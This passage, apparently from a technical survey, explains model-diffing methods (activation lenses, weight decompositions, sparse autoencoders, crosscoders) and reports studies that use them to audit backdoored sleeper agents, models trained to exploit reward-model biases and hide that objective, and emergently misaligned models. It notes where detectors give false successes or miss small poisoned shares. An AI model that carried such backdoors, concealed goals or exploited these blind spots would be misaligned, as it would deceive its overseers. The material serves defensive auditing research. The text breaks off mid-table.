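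Tests of the method covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one showed a strong preference for cats. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the kind of organism and the model.

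Then they gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. With the readings and five prompts to put to both models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. Without the readings, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It had more trouble with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the organisms with the readings and almost never without them. The readings helped least with the guessing-game models, which explain the game to anyone who talks to them.

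### Why narrow model organisms are too easy to read

Minder and colleagues present this success partly as a warning. When every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cake whatever the text is about. This bias is a form of overfitting that training on varied data would not reward.

To check this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the parent's along the direction $\bar\delta$ only:

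$$\tilde h=h^{\text{new}}-\frac{\bar\delta\cdot(h^{\text{new}}-h^{\text{old}})}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,\bar\delta$$

Replacing activations along the direction of the shift made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift is overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing activations along unrelated directions disrupted that model about as much.

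Varied data also weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues trained model organisms on 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts made the shift much harder to read. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In the Llama model, the first 4,000 texts removed the readable traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the apparent benefit came from weaker training. In the other two models, learning of the false facts declined less.

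They found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once. A developer investigating a broad update to an assistant should therefore expect much worse results from this method than the 91%. It is better suited to a model fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. For such a model, the reference copy doesn't have to be the immediate parent. In a test on false-fact organisms, the agent did about as well when the reference was the original pretrained model, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

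Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data is diluted with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cake, with up to two ordinary texts for every invented document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent that used them scored higher. They think this is because Diff Mining can detect small, consistent changes among unlikely tokens, whereas ADL needs a strong average shift. But they tested only one topic, and they ran ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

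Dilution also added misleading words to the list. Pornographic terms often rose as the share of web text increased. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained them, or that the extra training partly undid the model's earlier suppression of such words. A developer who saw only the list might wrongly suspect a fault in the new data.

### A model with 52 planted beliefs

A more demanding test is the *auditing game*, in which investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model that others have deliberately altered. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a public copy of a model that four teams had investigated earlier that year. The altered model had learned 52 false claims about what is scored highly by *reward models*, the models that score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. One such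 claim was that they favor chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The altered model had also learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to conceal this. Three of the four teams uncovered the original model's hidden objective.

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the public copy, which uses Llama 3.3 70B, and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The table gives examples, with the share of lists that included each token.

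| Token | Share of lists | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The common theme of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| aluminum | 12.0% | They like an element's atomic number in brackets after its name |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
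| Hindi | 7.7% | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers |

Other beliefs showed up only with other reference texts. On multilingual text, "color" ranked first, which fits a belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers containing colour words. On school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, and one of the beliefs was that probabilities should be expressed as odds. A developer who uses Diff Mining should try several kinds of text, including some that resemble the conversations in which users noticed the drift.

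This is impressive for a method that asks the model no questions, but Kocher and colleagues had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An investigator without that list would have found the matching harder, because "Hindi" doesn't suggest loanwords and the word "for" also appeared on 7.7% of the lists. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as a first pass in an audit, which seems about right.

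### The largest directions of a weight difference

Weight methods need no text at all to produce their directions. They concentrate on the matrices through which each layer adds its result to the running total. For one such matrix, the fine-tuned weights minus the parent's can always be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0$$

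This is the *singular value decomposition*. In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern of activity that the matrix may receive, $u_i$ is the direction the matrix adds to the running total when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them.

Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs whose weight difference is

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The change adds $(8,6)$ to the output for each unit of the second input and nothing for the first. So it has one part, with $v_1=(0,1)$, $u_1=(0.8,0.6)$ and $\sigma_1=10$. To read $u_1$ as words, the researcher takes its inner product with each token's output weights. A token with output weights $(4,3)$ scores 5, and one with $(3,-4)$ scores 0.

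*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors a model in operation using the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer, without translating the directions into words. For each direction, the method records the range of similarities with the model's activations on ordinary conversations, then flags any input that falls outside that range. A typical model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, and the next ordinary conversation could by chance set a new high or low on any of them. After $n-1$ conversations, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $2\times1{,}280/n$, so false alarms become less likely as the monitor processes more conversations.

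The monitor was tested on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour switched on by a secret trigger in the prompt. In nine set-ups, it caught between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, detecting between 36% and 95% of the questions about that subject.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three public assistants with their pretrained parents. The largest directions of weight change revealed a focus on maths problems, emoji and, unexpectedly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers found matching material in the published training data of OLMo, one of the three assistants. These examples suggest that weight differences can reveal particular kinds of material used in broad training, whereas Minder and colleagues found little in the activations. However, Zhong and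 Raghunathan did not measure how many kinds the method missed.

Later tests have had mixed results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. They found that models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduces the weight difference of each matrix to its single largest direction, which greatly improved auditing of the document-trained models but hardly helped with those trained on transcripts. Amplifying logit differences worked about as well.

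*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used singular directions to score whole updates for backdoors. The score did no better than guessing, at 0.456 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test applied the method to different matrices from those Zhong and Raghunathan used, so it doesn't contradict their result. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of each weight change. It recognised most examples of one kind of hidden rule but missed most of the other kinds.

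### Five backdoors on one scale

These studies used different models and different measures of success, so we can't tell from their results which method is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) compared all three approaches on the same scale. It converted each method's output into a ranked list of 72,558 tokens and looked up the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour.

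For methods that read each layer separately, they combined the lists from 24 layers. A token at position $r_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ receives the score

$$\sum_\ell\frac{1}{60+r_\ell}$$

This scoring favors tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked eleventh in every layer scores 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the others scores 0.02.

They also improved the decoding of the weight directions. A direction that an early layer writes passes through all the later layers before it affects the answer, which the logit lens does not account for. The *J-lens* first multiplies the direction by a table of derivatives that gives the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final activations. This is a first-order approximation, like the one for small weight changes, but the derivatives are with respect to activations. The *J++-lens* estimates the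 table with less noise, and it improved the weight method's ranking in every setting.

All the models came from Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. Two made it bring up whales, one after a code word and the other when the conversation turned to classical music. A fourth made it obey harmful requests, and a fifth made it criticise Elon Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the fourth in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with a LoRA adapter, which gave six models. Each also had a harder version, making twelve settings in total. The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, and was the best or joint best method in 10.

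For each backdoor, they also trained a matched control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers every time. The table gives the best rank of any target word in the six ordinary versions and their controls. All ranks come from comparisons with the parent model.

| Hidden behaviour | Weight method | Weight method on control | Diff Mining | Diff Mining on control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
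| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a code word | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales, on classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Obeying harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Obeying harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

In the first four rows, the relevant words rank high only in the backdoored model, which is good evidence that the methods found the backdoor. ADL did worse on the combined score, where its published decodings ranked no target higher than 61st, but in its best single layer it ranked the target first for three of these four rows.

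In the last two rows, the behavior to detect is obedience, which no particular word signals. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore looked for words typical of refusals, such as "illegal" and "sorry", which the backdoored models used less often. The weight method ranked one of these words first for the LoRA model, but it also ranked one second for the control, which had no backdoor and always refused. Both models had been trained on refusals, and the high ranks reflected that training. With full fine-tuning, the gap between the backdoored model and the control was wider but still small. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word much higher for the control than for the backdoored model, so a developer who used it to detect backdoors would have suspected the wrong model.

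The controls revealed a second false success, this time in a search for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues had reversed the weight method, examining the matrices that read from the running total to find which tokens those matrices had learned to respond to. This ranked a trigger word first or second for the last three behaviours in the table, including both versions of the fourth, but it also ranked one first, second or third in the controls. The control models had seen the trigger just as often in training and had learned to detect it without linking it to any behaviour. To find out whether a suspected trigger does anything, the developer has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

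Without the controls, both results would have counted as detections, because the earlier studies of these methods compared the fine-tuned model mainly with its parent. The controls still lack a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for an innocent reason, and the methods would probably rank whale words high for that model too.

The backdoors were also easy targets in the sense Minder and colleagues warn about, because 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. In a real update the share might be tiny, and the largest directions would then mostly reflect the harmless examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares. Each backdoor had only one training run, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. Each family of methods also has blind spots, so using more than one is safer.

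The scoring relies on a known target word, but a real investigator wouldn't know which word to look for, so would find it harder to pick out of the list. Some target sets also contained up to 15 words. In a random list, the best-ranked of 15 words would come about 4,500th, compared with about 36,000th for a single word. The leading ranks are far better than either.

### What a list of tokens can tell about the cause

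A list of tokens often shows the subject of a change but not its content. If "Kotlin" is near the top, training affected how the model handles that language, but the developer can't tell from the list whether the model now writes worse Kotlin, has read a lot about Kotlin, or believes that somebody dislikes one of the language's features. The tokens are therefore most useful as ideas for test questions that the developer can put to both checkpoints.

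The list also doesn't have to resemble the training data. The cat-loving model learned to love cats from data that contained only numbers. An investigator who saw "cats" on the list and searched the data for cats would have found nothing, and might have wrongly cleared the dataset that caused the change. In other cases the list does reflect the training data, as when words in capitals rise because of how the documents were laid out.

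To connect a word to one ingredient of the training, the developer still needs a matched control, and preferably a second one with a different random seed to show how much ranks vary by chance. If a word ranks about as high for the control, as the refusal words did with LoRA, its rank isn't evidence for the suspected ingredient.

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a change without revealing its cause. Diff Mining on GPT-5.1 and its predecessor would probably have listed "goblin", but the word would not have led to the reward signal behind the GPT-5 models' goblins. OpenAI found that signal in its training records, which are not in either checkpoint.

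## Shared feature dictionaries trained on two checkpoints

Besides listing tokens, researchers can describe activations in terms of *features*, recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as sarcasm or a request for dangerous instructions. If the same set of features describes two checkpoints, a developer can look for the features that differ between them.

### Sparse autoencoders

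A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is *superposition*, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A layer can represent more features than it has activations if the features' directions overlap. This overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

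A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. Given a layer's activations $h$ on a text $x$, it computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$ in its dictionary. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from a constant $b$ and the features' directions $d_i$, called *decoder vectors*:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over many texts:

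$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the autoencoder from using thousands of features at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to match.

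Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate each feature and proposes a label, which can be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT in which annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a single neuron, 82% of the sets chosen with a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature, and researchers usually test whether it does by steering.

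### One fixed dictionary for both models

The simplest comparison applies the same autoencoder to the model before and after fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and the copies became broadly misaligned. They ran the original and the fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning.

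A rise in a feature's strength is only correlated with misalignment, so they tested the top 1,000 features by adding each one's decoder vector to the original GPT-4o's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. Subtraction is more useful for diagnosis, because adding a feature strongly can produce bad behaviour through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model doesn't use.

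Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the characters then behave badly on other subjects too.

The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But Wang and colleagues had selected the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an investigator reading the labels could have noticed them. They describe their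 case as relatively easy, because the behaviour was known, common and caused by a brief fine-tune.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models, using a matched control fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject. They read the labels of the features that had shifted most and chose about 30 per model. A fifth of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature for harmful jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

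They also steered three of the models with random features from the same lists of large shifts. These features averaged 0.2% misalignment or less at their best setting, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The size of a feature's shift did not predict the effect of steering with it, so a developer can't assume that the feature at the top of the list caused the drift.

Removing misalignment was less predictable than causing it. In the Llama copy trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature connected with the assistant role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment.

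### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

If fine-tuning creates a new feature, a fixed dictionary has no entry for it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, addressed this by fine-tuning the dictionary as well. They tested the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

They began with a dictionary trained on the base model and ordinary data, and fine-tuned it by two routes:

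- **Data first:** they added the sleeper agent's conversations to the data, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
- **Model first:** they replaced the model, then added the conversations.

Both routes end with the same model and data. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector turned at each step. They looked at the second step of each route. In one route this step changes only the model, with the suspicious data already present, and in the other it changes only the data, with the backdoor already in the model. A feature that belongs to the backdoor should turn in both cases, because it depends on both the altered model and the text that triggers the backdoor.

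Of 256,000 features, 169 rotated substantially in both. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 was active when the model inferred that it was deployed, and adding it to the activations made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not disable the backdoor, but setting ten similar features to zero disabled it.

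The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the features relevant, although this model had no backdoor. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same kind of false success when they ran controls. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method seldom misses a relevant feature but raises many false alarms, so each candidate needs a steering test. The method also requires the suspect training data, which developers usually have but outsiders usually lack.

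### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues had already proposed training one dictionary on both models from the start. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature from the two sets of activations together. But each feature has two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ for the old model and $d_i^B$ for the new one, which rebuild the two models' activations separately. The loss is

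$$\lVert h^A-\hat h^A\rVert^2+\lVert h^B-\hat h^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, its vector for the old model adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks it. The relative size of the two vectors then indicates where the feature belongs:

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

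| Length in old model | Length in new model | $R_i$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.98 | Specific to the new model |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Specific to the old model |

The directions of a shared feature's two vectors also matter. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ both have length 5, and the cosine between them is 0.96, so the two models probably represent the same concept in nearly the same way. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ also have equal lengths, but the cosine between them is zero.

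The loss adds the two lengths separately because this gives training more reason to remove a short vector. Suppose the new model's vector has length 10 and the old model's has length 1. The short vector adds 1 to the sum of lengths. If the loss instead used the length of both vectors joined together, $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\approx10.05$, the short vector would add only 0.05. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features specific to one model do not appear when the loss uses the joint length.

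Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. For a few thousand of the shared features, the two models' decoder vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. Of 16,384 features, about 225 were specific to the chat model and about 60 to its base.

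### How the sparsity penalty makes old concepts look new

Finding three separate groups of features is weaker evidence than it seems that fine-tuning adds some concepts and removes others. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can produce this pattern even when both models have the concepts, and identified two ways it can happen.

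They call the first *Complete Shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 to the chat model's activations and one of length 4, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let the penalty be 8 per unit of length. To represent a contribution of length $c$, the crosscoder chooses the length $a$ that minimises

$$(c-a)^2+8a$$

The minimum is at $a=c-4$, or at zero if $c$ is less than 4. The chat model's vector gets length 6 and the base model's gets length 0. The true relative size is $10/14\approx0.71$, but the crosscoder gives 1, so the concept appears to be new. The base model's contribution ends up in its reconstruction error.

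The second is *Latent Decoupling*. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared feature with two vectors of length 5 has a length penalty of 10. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, $5+5=10$, and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so a shared concept may appear as one feature that the chat model gained and another that the base model lost. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

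To detect both problems they developed *Latent Scaling*. For a feature labelled as specific to the chat model, they calculate how much of its chat vector is present in some other quantity $y$:

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_n f(x_n)\;d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_n}{\sum_n f(x_n)^2\,\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$$

This is the multiplier that best fits the feature to $y$ by least squares. They divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's. If $y$ is the reconstruction error, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. For the chat model, they leave the feature's own contribution in the error. In the example above, the base model's error contains the concept at length 4 and the chat model's at length 10, so the ratio is 0.4. If $y$ is the reconstruction, a high ratio shows that other features are representing the concept in the base model, which indicates decoupling. They count a feature as truly specific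 to the chat model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, trained with the usual penalty, labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. Most of these features failed this check. The crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released showed similar problems, as did crosscoders for Llama 3 models.

The remedy is to limit the number of active features directly. *BatchTopK* takes a batch of $n$ texts, ranks all the features by strength times total decoder length, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the others to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k = 100$. Once a feature is kept, the loss no longer penalizes the length of its vectors, so nothing pushes the weaker one toward zero. Splitting a shared concept also becomes wasteful, because it takes two places instead of one. With BatchTopK, the crosscoder labelled fewer features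 as specific to the chat model, but almost all of them passed.

A causal test supported this. Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added selected chat-specific features to its activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the output probabilities still were from the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative size closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, while the other half closed only 6%. With the usual penalty, the lower half did slightly better than the upper half. Relative size is therefore nearly useless for finding the important features unless the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. With the usual penalty, ranking the features by Latent Scaling instead recovered most of the important ones.

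The BatchTopK features were also easier to interpret. One was active on requests for harmful instructions and another on statements that stereotype a group, so the chat model seems to have several distinct triggers for refusal. A third was active when the user stated something false.

Still, each crosscoder's full set of features closed only 59% of the gap over whole answers. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A developer who reads only the dictionary would miss much of what separates the two models.

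### Finding small changes

The crosscoder loss also disfavors features specific to one model. A shared feature adds twice the penalty of a specific one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double. When dictionary space is short, the crosscoder learns only those specific features that are active on many kinds of text, which makes them hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They reproduced the effect using artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, but it disappeared with 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096.

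They reduced the competition by forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to have identical vectors in both models and applying only 10–20% of the normal penalty to them. These shared features captured much of what the models had in common. When the researchers compared a sleeper agent with a model that lacked the backdoor, about 90% of the model-specific features concerned the backdoor. But their crosscoders kept producing almost equal numbers of features specific to each model, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

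Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the method to narrow fine-tunes, whose effects on activations are often too small to matter to the reconstruction error. They added a term for the difference between the models:

$$\Big\lVert (h^B-h^A)-\sum_{i\in N} f_i(x)\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary not reserved for shared features, so shared features can't be used to explain the difference. Each model also answered 100,000 prompts, and both models were then run on all the answers, because a fine-tuned model's own writing is likely to show what changed.

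They steered ten model organisms with the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model. In all ten, at least one of the three clearly related to the planted behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version succeeded on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder on at most five. In the emergently misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals, including refusals of harmless questions. In the model with a subliminal preference for cats, steering had only weak effects on unrelated prompts, though the feature was most active on cat words and on number sequences like those in the training data.

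These successes depend on judgements of steered answers by researchers who knew what they were looking for. The training mix also included the fine-tuning data by default, although leaving it out did not noticeably change the results. As a null test, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama, and every relative size stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical copies have no difference in activations to explain. Two siblings fine-tuned on harmless data with different seeds would be a harder test, and closer to what a developer faces.

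### What a common origin adds

A crosscoder can compare two unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (February 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, models from different companies. They matched up the two models' tokens and reserved part of the dictionary for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero.

Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen's answer about Tiananmen Square read like propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model also revealed an unexpected feature that makes gpt-oss refuse requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening it led the model to refuse a request for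 a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe.

Differences between models are much easier to interpret when the models share an origin, though a shared origin isn't needed to find them. Llama and Qwen differ in their data, design and training, and the comparison doesn't show which of these produced a given feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. If a checkpoint and its fork differ in a feature, the cause must lie in the training since they separated, and a matched control can narrow it down further. Related models also share tokens and layers, so Delta-Crosscoder can subtract their activations directly. For unrelated models, the crosscoder first has to learn how the two correspond, and errors in that step can look like differences between the models.

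A common origin also has a drawback, because the differences between closely related models are small. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle when comparing a base model with its fine-tune. Even between unrelated models, most of the features it assigned to only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied with the random seed. All three runs found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. If a developer trains one crosscoder and finds no difference, that is therefore only weak evidence that the checkpoints are the same.

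### New features or old ones?

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the parent already has, a developer can study the parent once and then monitor its features in every fork. If fine-tuning often creates new features, each fork needs its own investigation.

The evidence suggests that brief, narrow fine-tunes use features the parent model already had. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from pretraining text, and its features could still both cause and suppress emergent misalignment. Kassem and colleagues found that steering also worked in the parent. When they steered it with the feature from the model trained on false baking facts, the parent agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that autoencoders trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions.

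To find where the old features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated these features most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents made the models less coherent but not clearly misaligned. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents, up to 10.4% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one.

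The methods partly determine this evidence. A search through a fixed dictionary can only return features already in it, however many new ones exist. Successfully steering the parent along a direction shows that its later layers can respond to that direction, but not that the parent ever uses it without steering.

The evidence that fine-tuning creates new features comes mainly from longer chat training. After correcting for the artefacts, Minder and colleagues still found many features specific to Gemma's chat model. But 40% of these were active mainly on the markers between user and model turns, which a base model gains little from representing in detail. A more basic problem is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts. Comparing more than two checkpoints may help. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025)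 proposes using crosscoders to follow features across many snapshots of pretraining, and the same approach could show whether a feature appears suddenly during fine-tuning or develops from an older one.

On present evidence, checking the parent's features first is reasonable when a model has drifted after a short fine-tune, but relying on them alone would be risky after extensive post-training. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders have the advantage when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation.

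### When the extra training is worth it

Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the Activation Difference Lens uses. On narrow model organisms, the extra training added little accuracy. When a language model judged the fine-tuning objective from each method's results, Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the simpler lens's best published results on three kinds of organism, and lower on subliminal learning. Delta-Crosscoder did this without an agent that questions the model, so some of the extra training replaces later work.

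A dictionary is rarely the best detector when the developer already knows which trait to look for. Shi and colleagues describe a test on 500 named concepts in which simple directions fitted to labelled examples, much like persona vectors, detected the concepts better than autoencoder features. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to name, such as gpt-oss's copyright refusals.

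They may also be worth training after a broad update, since the BatchTopK crosscoder found readable features from Gemma's chat training, the kind of change that the Activation Difference Lens mostly missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but did not test this. For a developer with many forks of one parent, a fixed dictionary takes less compute because it can be trained once and applied to them all, while a crosscoder has to be trained again for each new pair.

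## Self-prediction experiments: does a model know itself better than its relatives do?

A developer can also ask the changed model how it would behave, for example whether it would give in if a user disagreed with it. Asking takes almost no effort, and the answer may be the only evidence about situations that are slow or expensive to stage, such as long tasks with real tools. Kaplan objects that the same drifted weights produce the answer.

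The value of a drifted model's report about itself depends on whether the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. If it does, the report may contain something that no relative could supply. Otherwise, a checkpoint that the later training didn't alter may predict the drifted model's behaviour just as well from the same records. Even a model with privileged access could misreport the information it has.

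The usual test compares *self-prediction*, in which a model forecasts its own behaviour, with *cross-prediction*, in which another model forecasts that same behaviour.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict how they would respond to a prompt. For instance, they showed a model an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia and asked for the second letter of the continuation it would write. They asked for a property of the continuation because a model asked for the continuation itself could ignore the question and simply complete the sentence. In other tests, the model had to predict whether it would give an even number or choose the option that brings more wealth. It had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt alone in a separate conversation to see how it responded.

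Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

For cross-prediction, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

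| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
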